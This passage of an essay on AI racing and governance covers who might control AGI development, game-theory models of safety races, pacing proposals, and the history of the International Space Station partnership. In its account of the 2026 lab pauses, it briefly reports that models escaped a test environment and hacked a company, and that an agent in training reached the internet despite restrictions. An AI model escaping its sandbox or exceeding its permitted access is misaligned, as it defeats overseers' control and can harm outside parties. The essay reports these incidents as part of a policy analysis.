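In most other respects the US government has held back. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) points out that the federal centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary.

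In China the state gives more direction. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030, and state-backed funds have invested in developers such as Zhipu. Ferguson quotes the head of state security, Chen Yixin, calling for "special protection of national strategic assets" in an article on national security. Yet the leading Chinese models still come from companies, which also seek outside investment. DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round in October 2026, Nairametrics reported. A Chinese company probably has less freedom to refuse its government than an American one, so private ownership is a poorer guide to who controls a company there.

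### Whether "company or state" is still a clean choice

The 2015 forecast treated a company and a security agency as alternatives, but in practice companies often work for security agencies. Ferguson cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude together with Maven, a data system made by Palantir, in its operations against Iran in 2026. Maven had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations by May 2025. Ferguson thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered in the campaign. Even so, a private company's general-purpose model was part of a military operation, and the Pentagon did not have to build its own.

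States also invest in AI companies. A group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round in November 2026, and the Saudi state-owned company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February, according to Nairametrics. People also move between government and the companies. OpenAI's board, for example, includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres. She later walked back the remark, but it raised the possibility that the state would also act as guarantor for private projects that have become very expensive.

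Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The national rivalry also intensifies the one between companies, and a firm can seek profit and present itself as a national champion without contradiction. A political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argues that AI rules would help China overtake the United States, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America keeps its lead.

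Tomasik's more cautious forecast, a close partnership between government and Google, has held up best of the forecasts from 2015, though with several companies in Google's place. In the United States, companies train the models, mostly with private investors' money, and the armed forces are one customer among many. It is much less certain who could stop a project, since the NSA only made a request and nobody has tested what would follow a refusal.

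### Could a government still take over?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that when a state might try to build AGI depends on the problem's surface area, meaning how much of it people can work on at the same time. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work. By 1942 physicists did know, so more money could speed up the work.

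They call the corresponding stage for AGI a "runway". At this stage, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and a huge project could solve the remaining engineering problems within several years. A state gains little from a crash programme before the runway but may gain a great deal once it is reached, and its leaders may also reason that their rivals could reach AGI just as quickly. Each side then has a motive to start at once, even if neither wants AGI for aggressive purposes and neither is sure that the runway has been reached. A government could switch quite suddenly from supporting international cooperation to racing.

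Levin and Maas suggest six kinds of evidence that the runway is near:

- Researchers can list well-defined sub-problems that would together produce AGI.
- They can estimate how performance grows with computing power, data and other inputs.
- Progress depends more on equipment that money can buy than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each bottleneck exist, and teams can try them in parallel.
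- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories, investors or governments, who may know things outsiders don't, start to behave differently.

Some of this evidence has changed since 2020. Levin and Maas noted that year that no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion. They took this as a sign that the people best placed to know did not think AGI was within reach. By the same reasoning, the sums that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised since suggest that investors now see ways to turn money into progress, though they may be paying for profitable coding tools rather than AGI. Disagreement about what AGI is also makes it harder to judge which sub-problems on the list have been solved.

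Governments can also pursue AGI too early. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative to pursue something close to what people now call AGI. Researchers understood far too little for the programme to succeed. Tomasik's list of government breakthroughs leaves out failures like this one. Levin and Maas reply that several premature sprints would not make a later, successful one less important.

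Their estimate of the cost has not held up. At their peaks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 percent of national income, which for the United States in 2020 meant some $80 billion a year. They judged that effectively only a few of the richest states, and no company, could afford an effort of roughly that size. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is more than twice as large, and the five companies' combined plans are about ten times as large. If companies can already pay for a sprint, a government has less reason to run one, and a government that wanted to replace their money would have to spend roughly as much as it already spends on defence.

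Much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI points out. But a government, unlike a company, could order cloud companies to turn their data centres over to one project. That would give the project far more computing power than any single laboratory has, without waiting for new chips. This may be the strongest reason to think that a takeover would speed up development. It would also disrupt every business that relied on those data centres, and governments have tended to accept such disruption only in wartime or similar emergencies.

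The motive for such a step may be growing. Alexander expected the US government to act if it noticed anyone becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. Ferguson describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He compares the present American lead to the years after 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. A government that believed such a lead was decisive might not want a company that answers to shareholders to control it.

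Financial trouble could also lead to a national project that nobody had planned. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion that autumn and got about half, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Ferguson works through a high estimate of $9 trillion in capital spending over five years. A 10 percent return would require $900 billion of profit a year, which would require about $2.7 trillion of revenue. If the revenue does not come and investors pull out, a government that thinks AI is vital to its security might rescue the laboratories and end up owning much of them, as some governments did with banks in 2008.

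However, the US government already gets much of what it wants by buying it. It can use the best models without paying for most of their development or taking the blame when a project fails. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the field in the hundreds, and a government that seized a laboratory could not force them to stay or to work as well as before. The present administration is also counting on leaving companies alone to keep the US ahead of China. A serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan or an election could change that policy.

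Gradual control therefore looks more likely than confiscation, at least while private funding lasts. Levin and Maas allowed for this. They thought a modern sprint could take the form of secret support for private companies, with the work spread over many places rather than scientists gathered at a remote site. Outsiders might then see only a change of policy or a new partnership with unexplained funding. The Super Intelligence Force and the NSA's request both show a government paying closer attention, but neither is publicly known to have moved any staff, computers or ownership from the companies to the state.

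## Does a race make developers less careful?

Several companies are now close together at the front of AI development. According to the 2015 argument, companies in this position will give up safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already turned that prediction into a small mathematical model. The model supports the claim that racing is dangerous, but it also suggests that a coalition of only some developers would help less than its advocates might hope, and that teams may be more careful when they know less about each other.

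### The model

Several teams compete to build the first AI, which Armstrong and his co-authors assume will be very powerful. The model has five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- **µ** is the highest possible capability. Safety only runs from 0 to 1, so µ also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
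- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of precautions, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

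The teams choose their safety levels once. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

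s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety.

### Two teams, worked through

If two teams are complete enemies (n = 2, e = 1), µ = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If their capabilities turn out to be 0.8 and 0.6, their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.3 and 0.1, and the more capable team wins. It would also have won if both had chosen total safety, so the risks they took created the chance of disaster without changing the winner.

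If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team, with a capability of 0.8, chooses a safety level of 0.4 and still wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, here 0.2. The rival could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. The leader wins again, and the chance of disaster is now 80 percent.

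Knowing the capabilities does make a lopsided race safer. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.8. But small leads are more common than large ones when capabilities are random, so the average risk is still higher than when nobody knows anything. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
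|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher µ. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

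Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought such ignorance fairly realistic, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when companies publish test results for each new model.

### What a coalition would change

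If every team joined a single project, the race would end. With no rivals, the project would gain nothing by cutting precautions, so in this model it would choose total safety.

A partial coalition reduces the risk much less than a full one. If three of five complete enemies merge, three competitors remain, and the risk falls only from 80 to 67 percent when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. This assumes the merged team is no more capable than its members were alone. If pooling their researchers doubled its lead, and everyone knew it, the merged team could be twice as careful. But if exclusion also made the nearest outsider twice as hostile, that gain would disappear, because the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity.

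Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects, building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims among the ways to reduce enmity. Buying shares in competitors would work similarly, since a company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins. Brundage noted in his review that Bostrom valued such cross-investment but did not explain how to achieve it in a competitive market.

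Openness about progress can raise or lower the risk for a coalition that still has rivals. For two teams with enmity of 0.5, the table shows that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when µ = 1. At µ = 2, private knowledge is safer, with a risk of 19 percent compared with 23 percent for public knowledge. Openness therefore helps only when hostility is low and risk-taking can win the race, and even then total ignorance would be safer. These results concern only knowledge of how capable each team is. The model does not cover the sharing of safety methods, which was one of Bostrom's main reasons for wanting collaboration.

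### Grace's and Brundage's objections

In *Superintelligence 28*, Katja Grace objected to the way Bostrom's book describes the race. She pointed out that if precautions had only drawbacks for a team, nobody would take them even without competitors. Because winning is worthless if the world is destroyed, a team taking no precautions would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. She concluded that many races would produce less safety than people want, but more than the bare minimum.

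The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* already allow for this, which is why the two enemies in the example choose 0.5 rather than 0. But as µ approaches 0, skill hardly affects who wins, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Grace's point also depends on developers judging the danger correctly, as the teams in the model do. The thought of losing everything will not restrain a company that wrongly thinks disaster is very unlikely.

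Brundage doubted that safety and capability conflict as much as the model assumes. He argued in the same discussion that if AI research moved towards systems that work closely with people over long periods, a safer system might also be a better one. Many researchers also seemed to care about safety, judging by how many had signed an open letter about it. He thought the model was useful mainly for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

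A reader replied that the problem is the cases where incentives do not help, so people should focus on those. That seems right, though incomplete. Every team will take the precautions that benefit it overall, and the race affects the rest.

The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, a significant burden when computing power is scarce. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many people joined his company because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), generally likes the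 effect but points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has reason to name a practice Anthropic values.

### Models in which developers can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

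A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. Starting from the threshold, both firms therefore do better by holding back if the hazard of racing is greater than

(1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose two firms would each raise their profits by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety advances half as fast as capability could. Racing then leaves both firms worse off if its hazard exceeds 10 percent a year.

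That does not guarantee restraint, because one firm may still gain by breaking away. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In this middle range, firms that trusted each other to hold back would have no reason to race. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though news reports usually describe the laboratories' position that way.

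Information about rivals supports restraint in this model, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If firms can hide their internal progress for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In a one-off choice, the leader can use knowledge of a rival's position only to judge how much safety it must give up. In a continuing race, each firm can also use that knowledge to respond when the other speeds up, and the expectation of a response discourages cheating. Real companies choose repeatedly, so this model is probably the better guide to whether they should open their work to inspection.

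Experiments with people also suggest that reactions to rivals matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players act as AI companies in a race that lasts nine rounds on average. A safe move takes a company forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves raise the chance that the company loses all its earnings and any prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the best predictor of an unsafe move in this game was the opponent's previous move. Players sometimes kept making unsafe moves even when the risk was high. The result comes from exploratory analysis of a simple game, but a real race would be more dangerous in one respect, because an AI disaster would also hurt careful developers and not just the one that took the risk.

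Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a shared speed limit might achieve. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. The first term is Nr rather than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule bound all three laboratories, a cut of only 0.25 percent would justify the delay, since no laboratory would gain or lose a place in the race.

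In this model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down a little and the chance falls to 57 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so the model is not evidence that racing is that dangerous. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

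Extra safety work also reduces risk less than one would expect, because companies use part of the gain to go faster. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would speed up and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Scott Alexander argued against similar openness in 2015, but in his example only the careful developer published. Delays, secret research or foreign competitors who read the results without publishing their own would bring the race back. A joint project would meet Gan's condition among its members if they put all their work into it.

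### One company at a time

OpenAI slowed some of its training on its own in the summer of 2026. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in early August it found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

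OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, did not follow. Four days earlier, it had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also pointed out that neither company was stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the pause was partly in OpenAI's interest, as Brundage had suggested such restraint might be.

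In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after an AI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026) reported that training resumed within weeks, with the internet cut off. The company later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Both times, a company under heavy competitive pressure slowed down somewhat without a promise that anyone else would, contrary to the crudest version of the race argument. But both pauses followed the company's own security failures, and both were short.

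Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Google had released four new models since the middle of October. Whether Anthropic can keep accepting such delays will be clearer once it is known whether this one hurt its competitive position.

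### Agreements, antitrust and law

Many people inside the companies do not expect such gestures to be enough. On 28 July their employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures a day later. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

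The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), experts thought the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would hold all of them to the same pace and check that they kept to it. So the letter is strong evidence that insiders feel the pressure the 2015 writers predicted, though their employers gave up very little when they signed.

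In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development. He warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reported. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed on the need for pacing.

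On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit does not prove that the companies had agreed on anything, but it shows that they can be sued for moving towards the restraint that would reduce the danger. Two weeks earlier, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the leading laboratories to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

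Six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, so in the model each laboratory gains as much from going faster as before.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, does include a speed limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

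- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators based inside the companies
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Anthropic already holds back its own new models for 14 days. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder and one of the plan's critics, argues that it does nothing to keep regulators in check and lets the biggest companies write rules that shut out competitors.

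A law of this kind would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same statute without making agreements with each other. They also wouldn't have to merge or hand their work to a government. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the most advanced AI by no more than a year cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent, a larger reduction than one laboratory achieves by slowing almost to a halt. The case for a joint project is therefore weaker if governments can pass and enforce such a law. But an American law would bind only the companies within its reach, and according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China already suspects that the talk of slowing down is a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up.

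## How the space station came to be built jointly

A joint project might include rivals that an American law cannot bind. Its advocates point to the International Space Station, where Americans and Russians have worked together for more than 25 years. But the station was not an alternative to racing, because Russia joined only after the United States had won the race to the Moon and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

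### From the Moon race to a station with allies

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957 and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. As Bradley (2013) recounts in *The Space to Lead*, President Kennedy had shelved NASA's plans for the Apollo spacecraft less than three weeks before Gagarin's flight. Eight days after the flight, he asked his vice-president to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The NASA rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised against a laboratory in orbit, because Soviet rockets could already lift far more than American ones. A Moon landing required a much larger rocket, which probably neither side had, so he thought the United States had an "excellent chance" of getting there first. Americans had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space when Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon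 landing on 25 May.

The United States was behind in the space race when it chose a goal that suited it, landing people on the Moon. Pace (2023) argues in *Global Space Futures* that prestige drove the decision, rather than science, economics or even military needs. This helps explain why the race ended so cleanly. Once Americans had walked on the Moon, the prestige had been won, and NASA's budget fell quickly.

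The rivals also cooperated while they were racing. From Kennedy's time they shared weather satellite data and mapped the Earth's magnetic field together, according to Harrison and Thomas (*NASA in the Second Space Age*, 2016). In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in the Apollo–Soyuz mission, which Pace describes as a symbol of hopes for détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. The mission also gave the Americans a look inside the secretive Soviet programme, which the military partly ran. But it left no shared facility, and each country went on to develop its own spacecraft.

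In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanent space station within a decade and to invite other countries to join. Pace writes that the partnership with Canada, Europe and Japan was meant in part to strengthen alliances against the Soviet Union. After three years of negotiations, Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed up in 1988. *Space Stations* (Smith, 2005), a history written for the US Congress, reports that they promised $8 billion worth of hardware at their own expense.

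NASA named the station Freedom. By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for it, more than NASA had originally estimated it would cost to build. NASA had spent most of the money on designing and redesigning the station and had launched nothing. It estimated that building the station and running it for 30 years would cost $90 billion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the figure at $118 billion. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station, according to *The 1993 International Space Station [I.S.S.] Plan*.

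### Why the United States invited Russia

President Clinton had already ordered a cheaper design that might use Russian equipment. That summer NASA drew up a version called Alpha, which included hardware bought from Russia but did not make Russia a partner. On 2 September the American and Russian governments agreed to cooperate more closely. The existing partners formally invited Russia to join on 6 December, and it accepted eleven days later.

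NASA said that partnering with Russia would let the station hold six people instead of four, be ready 15 months sooner and cost $17.4 billion instead of $19.4 billion. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) found that the $2 billion saving did not exist. Most of the claimed saving, $1.6 billion, came from finishing earlier, because NASA would no longer count 15 months of running costs as assembly costs. But NASA needed savings from Russian hardware to finish early, and Russia was contributing less than NASA had expected. GAO calculated that Russian participation would add $0.4 billion to the station's budget and at least $1.4 billion elsewhere in NASA's budget.

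Part of the extra cost came from changing the station's orbit to suit Russian launches. NASA had to tilt it 51.6 degrees from the equator instead of 28.8, which cut the load a space shuttle could carry there by about 13,000 pounds. GAO also counted two more shuttle flights at $373 million each. NASA objected that an extra flight cost only about $40 million in fuel and other expendable items. Using NASA's figure with the rest of GAO's still gives a net cost of about $1.1 billion. In 1998 a NASA official conceded that having Russia as a partner had added $1 billion.

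The political motives were stronger. Smith concludes that a primary one appears to have been getting Russia to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement meant to stop the spread of ballistic missiles. Russia had contracted to sell India advanced rocket engines and the knowledge of how to make them. The United States objected to the sale of the knowledge but not the engines. Russia claimed changing the contract would cost it $400 million. The 1993 deal included $400 million from the United States for work on the station, and Russia agreed at the same time to follow the missile rules.

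The Clinton administration also wanted to keep Russian aerospace workers in peaceful jobs when other states might have hired them to build missiles. It is hard to tell how well this worked. The United States later imposed sanctions on ten Russian organisations for supplying technology to Iran, but these did not include the Russian space agency or any of its main station contractors. Work on the station may have kept their engineers from helping Iran, or the United States may have been reluctant to punish its own partner.

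Russia gained money and a way to keep its space programme going. NASA had paid it about $800 million by 1998, and the joint design absorbed Mir-2, the station Russia had planned to build next. In return, Russia brought experience that the Americans lacked. NASA's only earlier station, Skylab, had housed three crews in 1973 and 1974, while Russia kept people aboard its station Mir continuously for almost ten years. Seven Americans lived on Mir between 1995 and 1998 to prepare for the joint station.

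### How the partners govern the station

The partners set up three levels of agreement. The top level is an intergovernmental agreement that they signed on 29 January 1998 and that came into force in March 2001, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Space Station* (1998). The second level consists of four memoranda that NASA made separately with its Canadian, European, Japanese and Russian partners. The third consists of more detailed implementing arrangements. Each level has to be consistent with the one above it.

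The intergovernmental agreement, reprinted in Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), calls the arrangement a "genuine partnership" but gives the United States the lead. NASA is responsible for overall management, making the parts work together, setting the general safety requirements and planning operations. The other agencies manage their own programmes and write the detailed safety rules for their own hardware. Joint committees try to decide by consensus, and the memoranda set out what happens if they can't.

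Each partner owns the modules it provides and registers them under its own name. Russia built Zarya, the first module, but the United States owns it because NASA paid for it. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules and over its citizens anywhere on the station. For patent purposes, an invention that an American makes in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan.

The same principle applies to crime. If a Canadian astronaut damaged the Japanese module, Canada could prosecute. Japan could ask Canada for consultations. It could then prosecute the astronaut itself if, within 90 days, Canada either consented or did not promise to send the case to Canadian prosecutors.

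The station has no common budget. Each partner pays for its own hardware and a share of the common running costs, and settles most other debts in goods and services. For example, Europe agreed to build two connecting modules and a windowed dome for NASA, which in return would launch Europe's Columbus laboratory and provide other services. A partner's contributions determine how much of the station it may use, and it can barter or sell part of that share. Harrison and Thomas defend this system, arguing that each country bears its own cost overruns and no legislature has to fund another country's industry. NASA's cash payments to Russia were the main exception.

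The partners also limited how much technology they would share. They normally exchange the data they need to connect their parts safely, but no country has to share anything its laws forbid it to. A supplier can restrict what the recipient does with protected data, and two partners exchange classified data only if both agree. A country can therefore attach a module to the station without teaching the others how to build one.

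Any country can leave the agreement with a year's notice. The station depends on Canada's robotic equipment, so if Canada leaves, it must make sure that the United States can keep using that equipment, in return for compensation. The agreement puts no such duty on Russia, although the station depends at least as heavily on Russian modules.

### What it cost and who paid

The five partners represent 15 countries, 11 of them in Europe. A Russian rocket launched Zarya on 20 November 1998, almost 15 years after Reagan's order and five after the invitation to Russia. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000, and the partners finished the main assembly in 2011, according to HuffPost Greece's *ISS*.

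NASA's estimates of the cost of building the station kept rising. Smith's figures exclude launch costs, and those from 1993 onwards also exclude the money already spent on Freedom.

| Year | Estimated cost of building the station |
|---|---|
| 1984 | $8 billion (in 1984 dollars, for Freedom) |
| 1993 | $17.4 billion |
| 2000 | $24.1–26.4 billion |
| 2001 | More than $30 billion, before cuts |

NASA attributed the last increase to its managers underestimating how complex the station would be to build and run. Russia's money problems contributed to the earlier increases. Zvezda, the crew's living quarters and the first module that Russia had to fund on its own, arrived more than two years late. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) reported that NASA expected to spend about $1.2 billion to protect the project in case Russia failed to deliver.

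American budget cuts hurt the other partners. In 2001 the Bush administration cancelled or put off several parts of the station to stay under Congress's spending cap. One was a vehicle that would have let more people escape in an emergency. Without it, the permanent crew was limited to three instead of seven. Some of the lost places would have gone to European, Japanese and Canadian astronauts. Their governments protested, but the 1998 agreement makes each partner's obligations depend on the money its legislature provides.

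Designing, developing and building the station cost more than $100 billion, according to NASA's *Enduring American Presence in Low Earth Orbit is National Imperative* (2026). Nobody can divide that sum exactly among the partners. *NASA IG*, an audit of plans to run the station until 2024, put American spending to date at $75 billion. In 2005 Europe, Japan and Canada expected to spend a total of about $11 billion. Smith found no reliable figure for Russia.

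The United States leads the space station partnership and pays most of the running costs. NASA's inspector general found that the international partners paid close to a quarter of the station's annual expenses (NASA OIG, 2019). NASA's own share is about $3 billion a year, according to GAO in June 2026, and about 60 percent of that goes on carrying crew and cargo.

### Dependence on Russia and the war in Ukraine

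When Clinton brought Russia in, Congress said that Russian participation should "enhance and not enable" the station. Smith judged in 2005 that the design had instead made the station dependent on Russia. Russian cargo ships kept it from falling out of orbit, Russian Soyuz capsules served as its lifeboats, and the crew lived in the Russian module Zvezda.

NASA became fully dependent on Russia to reach the station in February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home and NASA grounded the others for 30 months. Soyuz flights kept the station in use, and without Russia as a partner it would probably have stood empty. Russia carried the Americans free under a 1996 agreement, but its obligations were due to end in 2006. NASA could not just start paying for seats, because a law passed in 2000 barred most station payments to Russia unless Russia acted to stop transfers of weapons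 technology to Iran. The law could have kept American astronauts on the ground, even though missile control had been one reason for bringing Russia into the project. The Bush administration asked Congress to amend the law. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and had to pay Russia for seats until the American company SpaceX began flying crews in 2020, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*.

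Neither the United States nor Russia can now run the station alone, because their halves rely on each other and at least one person from each country must be aboard to operate them. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry one another's crew members without payment so that both countries would always have someone aboard. President Trump signed a new Russia sanctions act in September 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law*, 2026). Two months later NASA confirmed that the seat exchanges would continue, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Роскосмос и НАСА продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС*. Cooperation in orbit has thus continued despite the war, which 20 years of working together did not prevent.

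The most immediate dispute is about air leaks in a tunnel at the end of the Russian section. In June 2026, five of the seven people aboard sheltered in a SpaceX capsule while the other two prepared a major repair, but Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, then decided to apply more sealant instead. NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how dangerous the leaks are, and NASA has had to rely largely on persuasion because Russia controls its own modules. By October, Roscosmos seemed ready to close the tunnel permanently, which NASA had reportedly wanted, according to iDNES.cz's *Rusko by mohlo nadobro uzavřít tunel v části svého segmentu na ISS*.

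### Why China is not a partner

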